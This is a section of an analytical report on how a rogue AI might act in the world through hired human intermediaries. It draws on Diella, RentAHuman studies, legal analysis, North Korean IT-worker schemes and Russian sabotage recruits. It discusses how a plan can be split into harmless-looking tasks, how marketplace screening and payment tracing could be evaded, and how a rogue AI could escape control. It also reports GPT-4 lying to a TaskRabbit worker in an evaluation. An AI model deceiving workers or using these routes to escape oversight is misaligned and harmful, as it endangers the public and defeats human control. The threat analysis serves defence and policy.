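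Diella's formal powers are unclear. AI World notes that the constitution's rules on appointing ministers do not mention an AI. A presidential decree instead gave Rama "the responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, as quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government.

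A year later, little had changed. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own. The director of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications. According to DW, an IT expert said there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. Diella still works as a chatbot, with about 20,000 interactions a day according to the government figure in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

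The decree makes Rama responsible for Diella's functioning, but it is less clear who would be liable if Diella wrongly rejected a company's bid. ABC Color reports that the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he also promised that anyone with concerns could check the process manually.

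Diella's supposed independence also depends on the people who run it. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and operates the system, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. No evidence has emerged that anyone used Diella for this. But if Diella did award contracts, whoever controlled its instructions could decide who won while the avatar was credited or blamed.

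Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, has a much humbler job than Diella but far more actual authority. Staff follow its rota and instructions because the company that pays them told them Luna was in charge, just as ministry officials would obey Diella if the law and the prime minister required it. The company could withdraw that authority at any time by telling the staff to ignore Luna. An AI agent that turned against its employer in such a job could keep giving orders until somebody noticed, which might be long enough for a single fraudulent payment but probably not for a plan that takes months.

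## Hiring people as intermediaries

An AI agent without an employer has no staff to instruct, but it can try to pay people to act as intermediaries. An intermediary is a person who provides physical labor, a legal identity or social standing to an actor who lacks them. Andon Market's staff were intermediaries for Luna, and a company guaranteed their wages. A rogue AI would have to find people willing to work without such a guarantee, often for a purpose most of them would refuse to serve if they knew it.

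### What intermediaries supply and what they know

Some kinds of help are much easier than others to get from someone who doesn't know what it is for.

| What the person supplies | Everyday example | Could they supply it without knowing the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | A courier carries a parcel across town | Easily, since couriers rarely ask what is inside |
| Eyes | A neighbour checks whether a shop is open | Easily, if the question sounds ordinary |
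| A name | A mother guarantees her son's rent | Rarely, because the landlord asks her about the arrangement |
| A signature | A director signs a lease for her company | Sometimes, if she believes a false account of what the building is for |
| Standing | A former colleague recommends a job applicant | Yes, if the applicant has deceived the colleague |

An unwitting intermediary doesn't know the purpose of the work, just as a florist's driver doesn't know whether a bouquet is an apology or a birthday present. Such help is cheap because the worker thinks it is an ordinary job. But someone who doesn't know the purpose can't use much judgement. A person paid to buy a tin of white paint may well come back with the wrong white if nobody mentions that it has to match a wall.

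A paid and aware intermediary knows that the work is criminal and does it for the money. He can solve problems as they come up, but he wants extra pay for the risk. If he thinks there is a 5% chance of a prison sentence that he would pay $100,000 to avoid, he would want at least 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000 on top of his normal rate. He also knows enough to betray whoever hired him.

Committed allies share the hirer's aim or are attached to the hirer, so they need little pay. Karnofsky's scenario with few AIs depends on such allies, and nobody knows how many there would be.

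Many intermediaries are only partly aware of what they are helping with. A man paid generously to carry a sealed bag and told not to ask questions may suspect something and prefer not to find out. Human fraudsters who work at a distance have relied on such helpers, and courts don't always accept the helpers' ignorance as an excuse.

### Paying for work out of sight

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for cases where the person who pays (the principal) can't fully see what the person doing the work (the agent) is doing, and the two want different things. For example, someone who pays a student to water her plants while she is on holiday won't know whether he did it until she gets home. Here the AI would be the principal and a human would be the "agent", so "hirer" and "worker" are clearer.

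An AI that hires someone to water plants can't check them in person. It has to rely on what the worker sends, and a photograph of wet soil may be old or come from an image generator. If the job is to observe something, the AI can hire several people and compare their answers. If each of three workers independently gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90). This is cheap for a question like whether a shop is open. Comparing answers doesn't work for a job that has to be done once, such as moving a box. The AI could send a second person to check on the box, but that person would then also know where it is.

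A worker may also take the money and do nothing. Online marketplaces reduce this risk by holding the payment in escrow until the hirer approves the work. But someone at the platform has to settle disputes, and a hirer with a criminal purpose would not want to explain the job. The AI also can't sue or turn up at the worker's door. Its best protection is probably the promise of more work, because a worker who expects ten more jobs at $50 each would lose $500 by cheating.

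Workers can also report a hirer to the police. Hiring people who don't know the purpose of the work saves money, but a worker who becomes suspicious has little reason to protect the hirer and has a record of all its messages.

All of this requires money in advance. Luna had $100,000 from Andon Labs before it hired anyone, but a rogue AI would have to earn money, steal it or persuade someone to give it some. Errands need not cost much, but the cost rises quickly if the work requires people who know they are breaking the law.

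The best-known early case of an AI enlisting a worker is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with impaired vision, and the worker helped. However, a researcher was operating the website for GPT-4 and had pointed it towards TaskRabbit. The test is evidence that a model would lie to keep a worker's help, but not that it could find and pay one unaided.

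### RentAHuman in its first weeks

By 2026, AI agents could send messages and make payments without a researcher's help. In early February that year, software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). People list their skills and location, and an agent can search the listings, post a job and pay, all through software. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a joke, though one that points to a real limit on what AI can do. The site took payment in cryptocurrency at launch, so an agent without a bank account could in principle use it.

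The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gives the site's own early figures of more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active AI agents, or about a thousand workers per agent.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) made the first systematic study of the site in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 publicly visible job posts, which dated from roughly the previous two weeks. Each post had an identifier that showed how it had reached the site. People using the ordinary web page had made 204 posts. The other 99 (32.7 per cent) came through channels that let software post directly. Of these, 47 used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and 52 used a key that the site issues to programmers.

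After excluding two joke posts offering about a million dollars, Mehta and Deshkumar found that prices ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. They counted 14 jobs that required someone to be at a particular place, or 8.3 per cent of the 168 posts that were still open. The number among all 303 posts may be higher.

The two researchers independently judged whether each post was a security concern, and then sorted the worrying ones into six classes of abuse:

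- creating accounts for fraud
- posing as somebody else at work
- gathering information about places, people or organisations
- faking popularity on social media
- getting round login checks
- abusing sign-up rewards

They agreed well on whether a post was a concern, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Some posts in these classes are benign. The largest class, information-gathering, has 12 posts, and seven of them came from one automated system that asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar also counted as a concern a post from an account called Clawdia, which asked somebody to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. They describe this as a direct line from software to the physical world with no apparent human review. But the post named the man as the agent's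 own user, so he presumably knew about the request.

Some of the more worrying posts asked outright for help with fraud, and people still applied. One request for help with login codes drew 79 applications. Applying takes little effort, and some applicants may not have read the post carefully, but the response suggests that a dubious request doesn't put everyone off.

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules based on keywords and on warning signs such as many openings at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 posts, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one harmless. They conclude that basic screening would work and that the site appeared to have none. However, they tested the rules on the same posts they had read before writing them, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. They also classified two borderline posts as abusive after the rules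 had flagged them. They acknowledge that a careful criminal could avoid detection by using different words.

#### Which figures to trust

A programmatic post need not come from an autonomous AI. A person can write a short script that posts twenty jobs, and an AI agent can post exactly what its user dictated. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, such as one account that posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Software probably did the posting, but a human could still have decided what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar call 99 a minimum for automated posting, because some bots use the ordinary web page. AI agents acting on their own initiative might account for anywhere from none to most of the 99.

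Two cases look more like an AI's own initiative. An account called Cursor Agent posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programming tool, and the programmer may not have known that the assistant was offering work to strangers. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with precise dimensions, and explained, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar think an AI wrote this post unaided. A person imitating an AI for fun might equally have written it, in a month when journalists were writing about the site.

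Some totals in the study contradict each other. The text gives 50,953 applications, but the table that breaks them down by channel adds up to 29,953. The screening test counts 51 abusive posts, but the six classes of abuse contain only 35, so at least 16 have no class. The abstract gives $25 as the median for the abusive jobs, but that is the median for nearly all the posts. The medians for the six classes range from $1 to $60, and the $60 figure is an hourly rate.

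The figures for filled jobs conflict too. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places, because one post can ask for hundreds of workers. According to one sentence, 295 of the posts were at least partly filled, which can't be right when 168 were still open. The next sentence makes sense only if 295 is the number of filled places, or 2.4 per cent of the total. A table gives 0.8 per cent, but by either figure almost none of the places were filled.

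The counts of posts, the split between channels, the number of places and the median asking price seem safe to use. The number of abusive posts should be given only as a rough range of 35 to 51, because it depends on judgments such as how suspicious a phone call to a library is. The number of applications is unsafe to use, though even the lower total is about 99 per post. None of these figures is evidence that an AI agent got a physical job done for $25, because $25 is what employers offered, and hardly anyone had been hired.

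The workers also had a principal-agent problem. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back. Of the 37 posts marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that employers commonly get work out of applicants without hiring them, but employers who gave up on a post could have left the same record. An Ars Technica reporter who spent two days looking for work on the site earned nothing. If this is typical, experienced workers will learn to avoid anonymous software that offers work, and a rogue AI would share that software's bad reputation.

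### Later evidence and current screening

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports a later search, on 31 May, of RentAHuman and two smaller rivals. It found 981 posts, all but one on RentAHuman, and 779 remained after advertisements and other posts that offered no actual task were removed. When YeckehZaare checked the rivals again in August, one had no open jobs and the other had four, so RentAHuman was still the only market of any size for people who want to work for AI agents.

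Of the 779 tasks, 378 (48.5 per cent) involved doing something in the physical world. Mehta and Deshkumar counted only jobs at a set place, while YeckehZaare also counted things people could do near home, so this figure is not evidence that physical work has grown since February. More than half of the posts (404) had already been cancelled.

The site labelled no employers as agents or bots in the February posts, but by May it had done so for 72 posts. Of these, 75 per cent asked for physical action, compared with 45 per cent of the posts labelled human. This is what one would expect if AI agents hire people mainly for tasks the agents can't do themselves. But the 72 posts came from only 20 names, 30 of the posts were research fieldwork, and nobody had verified the labels. YeckehZaare calls the difference a hypothesis.

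He mainly studied the proof that employers on the site, who can't see the work being done, require from workers. They required photographs in 37 per cent of tasks, proof of the worker's identity in 31 per cent, video in 27 per cent and proof of location in 11 per cent. Roughly a fifth of the posts required repeated work, availability or evidence. These requirements would help an AI check the work of people it hired, but they would also help investigators, because a dated photograph from an identified worker at a known place is evidence that a criminal would normally avoid creating.

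Neither study followed jobs to completion, and nobody seems to have published an independent count of how many RentAHuman workers finished a job and got paid. The company instead advertises its supply of workers. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile on the start-up investor's website, includes Liteplo's claim of 500,000 users within two weeks, and RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now gives a count of more than 787,000 profiles.

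The home page describes how a hirer checks a worker's verification, reviews the proof and releases the payment from escrow. An AI agent may choose the worker. These steps all protect the hirer, and the page mentions no screening of posts or of whoever writes them. The company may screen posts without advertising it, but no researcher seems to have tested this since February.

Older marketplaces at least have rules. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* prohibits tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others, and Fiverr's *Community Standards* requires users to obey all applicable laws. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans tasks that require workers to register on another website, which would rule out much of the account fraud that Mehta and Deshkumar found. (Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *FAQs*.)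 These rules only work when someone notices a post that breaks them. Terac, a paid-task platform, goes further by using AI to check every posting automatically, including its instructions, links and screening questions, according to its *Opportunity Policy*.

### Who is responsible for the crime

If a rogue AI got unwitting people to carry out parts of a crime, it might be hard to say who had committed it. Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, examines this problem under UK law in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). He argues that AI agents will soon be able to plan crimes, split them into tasks that each look innocent, and hire people for those tasks through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. His main example is an attack that begins with shopping, a rental and research, all of them legal. A worker who does one of these tasks has no reason to suspect the rest.

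When a human plans a crime and uses an unwitting person to carry it out, English law has long held the planner guilty. In a sixteenth-century case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. The wife was innocent because she knew nothing of the poison. The court convicted Saunders of murder, as though he had given the child the apple himself. Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent.

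An AI that arranges a crime can't itself be found guilty, because it has no legal personality and courts don't regard software as capable of criminal intent. Krook works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI agent, its developer or the hired worker could be liable.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gives a lawful instruction and the AI commits a crime | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
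| A user tells the AI to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the AI | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Several AI agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

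Krook considers twenty combinations of scenario and party and finds clear liability in only one, where a user orders a crime. In ten others, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the remaining nine he finds none. He concludes that a "responsibility gap" exists and that the law needs to change.

Krook's count of nine combinations without liability, out of twenty, makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine concern the AI itself, and it is unsurprising that a tool can't be convicted. The table also has only eight plain noes, so Krook must have added one of the three "unlikely" entries to reach nine. The twenty combinations are not equally common either, since most crimes committed with an AI's help so far have probably had a criminal user, and that is the scenario with the clear answer.

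The gap is real for a rogue AI, though. If the AI acts against its user's wishes and the workers know nothing, nobody is guilty under the first row of the table. Krook points out that when the user is unknown, the worker may be the only human the police can identify, so they would have a strong incentive to find a way to blame him.

Under English law, an accomplice must know the essential facts of the crime to be liable, but a worker who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it may count as knowing. Since the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person in England can also be guilty of assisting a crime that he believes will happen, even if it never does. Krook understates this risk when he writes that helpers generally escape liability in such cases.

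Users, however, may face less legal risk than he suggests when an AI goes further than they asked. He relies on an older rule that someone who joined in one crime could also be guilty of a worse one they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of what the person intended.

Krook would make users and workers strictly liable (guilty without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for serious harm to the public. He rejects punishing AI agents because they can copy themselves and have no body to imprison. Strict liability might make people more careful about accepting work from anonymous software. But courts would also convict some people who sincerely believed they were running a $25 errand, and the rule would not deter an AI.

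A civil court might have as much trouble as a criminal one. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) considers who the other party to the contract is when an AI agent posts a job and a person accepts, and suggests it could be the developer, the account owner or the platform. A worker hired by Amina's bakery software could claim his wages from Amina, but one hired by a rogue AI might have nobody to sue, like the mill that sent the AI flour on credit.

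### Splitting a crime into monitored steps

Krook's plan works because each worker sees one harmless task and nobody sees them all. A rogue AI would struggle more with steps that somebody is already watching because the goods, the place or the payment is sensitive.

Some decongestants contain pseudoephedrine, which criminals can turn into methamphetamine. Since 2006, shops in the United States have had to check each buyer's identity, record the sale and limit how much one person can buy. Criminals responded by sending many buyers, each of whom stayed within the limit. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported that electronic tracking of sales had not reduced the number of illegal laboratories. The number did fall in Oregon and Mississippi, the two states that had started to require a prescription.

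Splitting the purchases got around a limit on each buyer, but it was much less useful against a condition that every buyer had to meet. Ten hired strangers can buy ten times as much as one, but they can't buy a prescription drug if none of them has a prescription. Hiring more buyers would also help little with a sensitive DNA order if the firm requires evidence of a laboratory and a legitimate project. An AI would then have to hire somebody whose job qualifies them to place the order, and that person would probably understand what it was for.

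Monitoring also makes it harder for workers to stay unwitting. If a supplier asks what the goods are for, or a guard asks why a worker has come, the worker may repeat the hirer's false explanation in good faith, and one plausible lie might be enough. But a second question that he can't answer gives him a reason to wonder, and if he invents an answer he is no longer innocent. The AI then needs a paid helper who knows about the deception, and who will charge more and might betray the AI.

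Payments can connect tasks that look unrelated. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add together those they know one person made in a day. Breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was legally obtained. An AI that paid twenty workers in cryptocurrency from a single wallet would leave a public record of all twenty payments. It could use several wallets, but anyone who found one worker could trace the payment back and perhaps find the others.

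A marketplace can see every job an account has posted, so it is well placed to spot a harmful plan split into harmless-looking jobs. Checking each post separately wastes this advantage. Terac's automatic check, for instance, considers what participants see, and in a well-split plan each participant sees something harmless. Checking all of an account's jobs together would be better, but it is difficult because many honest customers also hire a van, buy tools and ask about opening hours in the same week. An AI could also spread its jobs across several accounts or marketplaces so that no company sees enough of them to notice. It would then need to pass any required identity checks and build a good payment record for each account.

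Even when nobody is watching the individual steps, someone or something has to combine the results. In a fraud or the theft of a company's files, the AI can do this alone on a computer, and a hired person may only ever run one errand. If the plan ends with a physical object, a person has to assemble the parts and sees all of them at once.

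## Human operators who work at a distance under other people's names

An American company can't legally hire a programmer who works for the North Korean government. He can't apply under his own name, open a US bank account or come to the office. Russian intelligence officers have a similar difficulty in Europe, where governments have expelled hundreds of them. Both countries have used local people to get round the problem. Some of those people ended up in court, which left a fairly detailed record of what they achieved and how they were caught. A rogue AI would face many of the same obstacles, so this record is some of the best evidence on how it might fare.

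### North Korean IT workers

North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers around the world to take remote jobs under other people's identities. US officials say the workers' wages help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. The workers can do the job from anywhere, but an employer also wants valid papers, a bank account for the salary and, usually, an address in its own country where it can send a company laptop.

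From her home in Arizona, Christina Chapman helped overseas IT workers pass as US citizens. She kept their company laptops there, so employers believed their new staff were in the country. A US Department of Justice court paper dates her part in the scheme from October 2020 to October 2023. *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), a Justice Department statement on the IRS website, adds that she received wages in her own accounts and sent money abroad.

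The workers used 68 stolen identities and defrauded two international businesses and 309 US companies, including a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. They earned $17.1 million (Fortune, 2025), an average of about $55,000 per US company. Most American programmers earn well over that in a year, so many of the jobs probably lasted only months. The workers also tried to get into two US government agencies but mostly failed.

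The scheme collapsed when investigators searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. One search could do so much damage because she kept the laptops for so many of the jobs in one place. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. An FBI official said at the time that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". He wanted to deter other helpers, but his statement fits how the scheme worked.

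Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both from New Jersey, took part in a similar scheme from about 2021 to October 2024. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) reports that the scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans, reached more than 100 US companies and brought in over $5 million. The companies lost at least $3 million more on costs such as legal fees and network repairs. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who kept laptops at home, including Zhenxing Wang. In April 2026 a court sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months.

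The two men also set up companies with no staff or business of their own, which received the workers' pay and made the workers look like employees of an American firm. Unlike Bayern's memberless companies, these had human owners whom the police could arrest.

Other firms unknowingly gave North Korean tech workers social standing. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX Systems says that a growing number of recruitment agencies vouch for these workers and claim to have checked their backgrounds. An employer that trusts the agency may do less checking of its own.

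The helpers in the Wang case collected nearly $700,000, about 14 per cent of $5 million. This is one of the few figures for what it costs to borrow a name and an address over several years. The money also compensated the helpers for the risk of prison, which they may have underestimated.

A job inside a company also gives access that an outsider would have to break in to get. In early 2024 an overseas worker in the Wang scheme, using somebody else's identity, spent several weeks in the systems of a US defence contractor and obtained technical data covered by export controls. The RAND report on AI secrets treats an insider with modest skills as comparable to ten experienced professionals working from outside.

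#### How much the work brings in

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team is a group of governments that reports on breaches of UN sanctions against North Korea. According to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), the team estimates that a North Korean IT worker typically earns between $3,500 and $10,000 a month. The Chapman case fits this range, since each of the 68 identities would have earned about $7,000 a month if all had been in use throughout the three years.

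Fortune cites UN estimates that such work earns North Korea up to $600 million a year. Earning that much would take between 5,000 and 14,000 workers at the monitoring team's rates. The $600 million figure depends on guesses about how many workers have not been found.

North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts are separate and bring in much more. WorldECR (2025) gives the monitoring team's totals as at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single theft from the exchange Bybit. Hackers stole most of this, although the team found that some IT workers took part directly in thefts.

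#### Prosecutions and AI use

On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and searches of more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas (*Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse the two arrested men of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026). The department did not say whether their case was connected to the Texas searches, and no court has yet tested the charges.

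Investigators seized about 187 devices in the Texas operation, fewer than five per suspected site. Chapman alone had more than 90 laptops. If smaller sites are now typical, the operators lose fewer devices in each search, but they need many more helpers, any of whom might talk to investigators.

AI has made the workers' skill less important. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operators who couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English were using its Claude models to pass technical interviews and keep their jobs. The AI did much of the work, while people supplied the identity, the address and a face for video calls. Anthropic could describe only the accounts it had noticed, so its report doesn't show how common this is. But these cases are evidence that an AI agent could do the job itself if people supplied those three things.

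### Sabotage by recruits in Europe

Russia has lost much of its ability to send its own officers into Europe. Radio Svoboda's *С 2022 года Кремль провёл в Европе больше 150 гибридных атак* reports that European countries have expelled more than 600 Russian agents since 2018 and that Russia turned to recruiting civilians instead. The Russian-language article summarizes research by two think tanks, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in the Netherlands and GLOBSEC in Slovakia.

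ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including arson, vandalism, bombings and planned killings. Poland had the most, with 31. The researchers identified 172 people involved, about 95 per cent of whom had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Some 44 had criminal records and 11 were under 18. Money was the main motive for almost all of them. About half had travelled to the target country for the job, and most of them received only a few hundred euros.

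According to Radio Svoboda, only 58 per cent of the 172, about 100 people, knew who was directing them. ICCT classifies 26 people as "believers" with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, and all but one of them knew. So roughly 75 people knew they were working for Russia and did it without any clear commitment to its cause. In the case of an actor with no followers, these 75 are more worrying than the 26 believers, because money was apparently enough to recruit them.

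#### Incident counts

The published counts differ because researchers use different criteria. AP had recorded 59 incidents by March 2025, but its list includes cyberattacks and propaganda. ICCT counts only incidents it can confidently attribute to Russia. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but rarely identified the people responsible.

The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* reports the most recent figures, which come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. The IISS found that incidents rose by 16 per cent in the year to September 2026, with arson attacks up from 7 to 14 and incidents involving explosives up from 4 to 11. But the article also says that arson rose from 7 to 16 per cent of incidents and explosives from 4 to 12 per cent, which implies that the total fell from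 about 100 to about 90. The shares may be based on a different total, so the doubling in arson is safer to cite than the overall trend.

Arrests are common, though there seems to be no reliable total for Europe. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) reports that at least 20 people in Lithuania and Poland faced terrorism-related charges over parcels that caught fire in DHL warehouses in 2024.

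#### The Leyton warehouse fire

On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. The client was the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary group that the UK had banned as a terrorist organisation. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) explain who recruited whom and what each man knew.

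Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, had joined an online Wagner channel and begun messaging two accounts, one called Privet Bot. He accepted the job and offered it to Jake Reeves, an online contact in Croydon. Reeves recruited a college friend, Nii Kojo Mensah, who found two more men. One of those knew a driver through his mother. Of these men, only Earl knew that the fire was for Russia. A jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement, so he seems to have been an unwitting intermediary.

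The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage, and sixty firefighters attended. A lorry driver who had been in his cab tried to put it out, and neighbours had to leave their flats, but nobody was hurt. The Wagner accounts complained that the work was clumsy and apparently refused to pay in full. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves expected £8,000 and Mensah £20,000, but the court found no evidence that Mensah was ever paid. According to LBC, the court heard that the men who set the fire were "amateurs" who never received the money they had hoped for.

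Earl then began planning attacks on a Russian dissident's restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair, and talked of kidnapping the owner. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire.

| Man and age at the time | Part | Arrested in 2024 | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, 20 | Took the job from Wagner and passed it on | 10 April | 23 years, including 6 on licence (supervised release), also for the Mayfair plan and drug offences |
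| Jake Reeves, 22 | Recruited Mensah for both plans | 18 April | 13 years, also for agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service |
| Nii Kojo Mensah, 21 | Recruited two others and filmed the fire | 19 April | 10 years |
| Jakeem Rose, 21 | Lit the fire | 1 August | 9 years and 10 months, including 10 months for carrying a knife |
| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | Found the driver and waited in the car | 1 August | 8 years |
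| Ashton Evans, 19 | Took no part in the fire, but knew of Earl's plans and didn't report them | 22 May | 10 years, also for dealing drugs |

According to the CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023.

The judge counted the terrorist connection against the men, rejecting the defence's argument that it should not matter because they had known nothing of Russia. She compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case without caring what is in it. His crime is more serious if the case holds medicine for a gravely ill person than if it holds somebody's lunch. The men's ignorance of the purpose reduced how much the connection added to their sentences, but did not remove the increase. Krook worries that hired workers may escape liability because they don't know the wider plan. At Leyton, knowing that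 they were committing arson was enough to make the workers liable.

It is less clear whether the recruits were loyal to anyone. ICCT classes Earl's group as believers, but the judge concluded that Earl was mainly greedy and that his support for Russia might have been role-playing. Reeves said he had discussed the Mayfair attacks only to get the money he was owed for the fire, and the judge accepted that he might have hoped to trick Earl into paying. Evans claimed he was stringing Earl along to get a refund on some poor-quality cocaine, but the jury convicted him. Even after a trial, it is hard to tell how many people in the Mayfair plan intended to carry it out.

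#### Quality of the recruits

Like Leyton, other recruits have been clumsy. ICCT describes two attempts in September 2024 to burn equipment at a Lithuanian manufacturer that supplied Ukraine. The second pair of recruits travelled from Spain and failed to set the equipment alight. The organisers also sent someone to assess the damage, presumably because they didn't trust the recruits' reports.

IISS considers untrained people recruited online by far the largest group involved, and some don't know what is in the packages they carry. It also finds that a growing number of recruits use more complex methods, including explosives. The campaign as a whole has not achieved its strategic purpose, since European countries have kept sending military aid to Ukraine and increased their own defence spending. The conflict monitor ACLED similarly describes the operations of Russia's local recruits inside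 Ukraine as largely symbolic.

Some plots could have killed many people, though. The DHL parcels that burned may have been a trial for attacks on transatlantic cargo flights, according to a Washington Post report based on current and former CIA officials and relayed by The Moscow Times. Carrying such a parcel takes little skill. Making the device is difficult, but a campaign needs only a few people who can do it.

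People with longer ties to Russia have also carried out more ambitious work. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland, and one train narrowly missed the damaged section. ICCT reports that one of the three had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed attack on a factory. The men entered Poland for the job and left straight afterwards for Belarus, where Polish police could not follow.

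### Money mules and violence ordered online

Criminal groups also use strangers this way, without government backing. Online fraudsters, for example, need bank accounts that don't lead back to them, so they use money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, usually for a fee and sometimes without knowing where it came from. In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, police identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters. They arrested 1,013 people, fewer than one in ten of those identified. A mule may be useful only until the bank notices, but fraudsters can replace one fairly easily.

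Gangs also order beatings, bombings and murders online and pay young people, often teenagers, to carry them out. Europol set up a task force called GRIMM in April 2025 to combat this. In its first six months, police arrested 193 people. Of these, 63 were suspected of carrying out or planning the violence, 84 of recruiting, 40 of helping in other ways and only six of ordering it.

These figures count only the people police found, so they don't measure how often paid attacks succeed. They suggest that people will take serious risks for a client they have never met. The low number of suspected clients also suggests that catching the attackers often doesn't lead police to the client.

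### How similar an AI's position would be

North Korean workers and Russian handlers have a state behind them that is known to exist and can pay recruits before an operation earns anything. Earl probably believed that Privet Bot could pay because the account belonged to Wagner, whose main online channel had more than 500,000 subscribers. An AI agent would start with neither money nor a reputation, but it might not need much of either. Most of the travelling saboteurs ICCT studied accepted a few hundred euros, and Earl had no obvious way to check who was behind Privet Bot. He kept working for it even after it apparently refused to pay the full fee.

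A human voice or face seems to matter in some of these operations and hardly at all in others. North Korean workers have to get through job interviews, and Kejia Wang travelled to China in 2023 to meet his overseas contacts, including one he knew was North Korean. Those contacts were trusting him with millions of dollars, which may explain the meeting. The Justice Department's statement on Chapman describes no such meeting, and Earl dealt with Wagner through text messages. An AI could have written Privet Bot's messages, and it can now fake a face on a video call, as the fraudsters who deceived Arup did, but it couldn't have met Kejia Wang in person.

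The biggest difference may be a safe home country. According to AFP's *US jails men over IT worker ploy funding North Korea weapons*, eight other people charged in the Wang case were still at large outside the US in April 2026. The judge in the Leyton case said that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals* reports that IISS considers arrests unlikely to deter the intelligence services giving the orders. Russia can therefore treat a failed operation as a small loss and try again.

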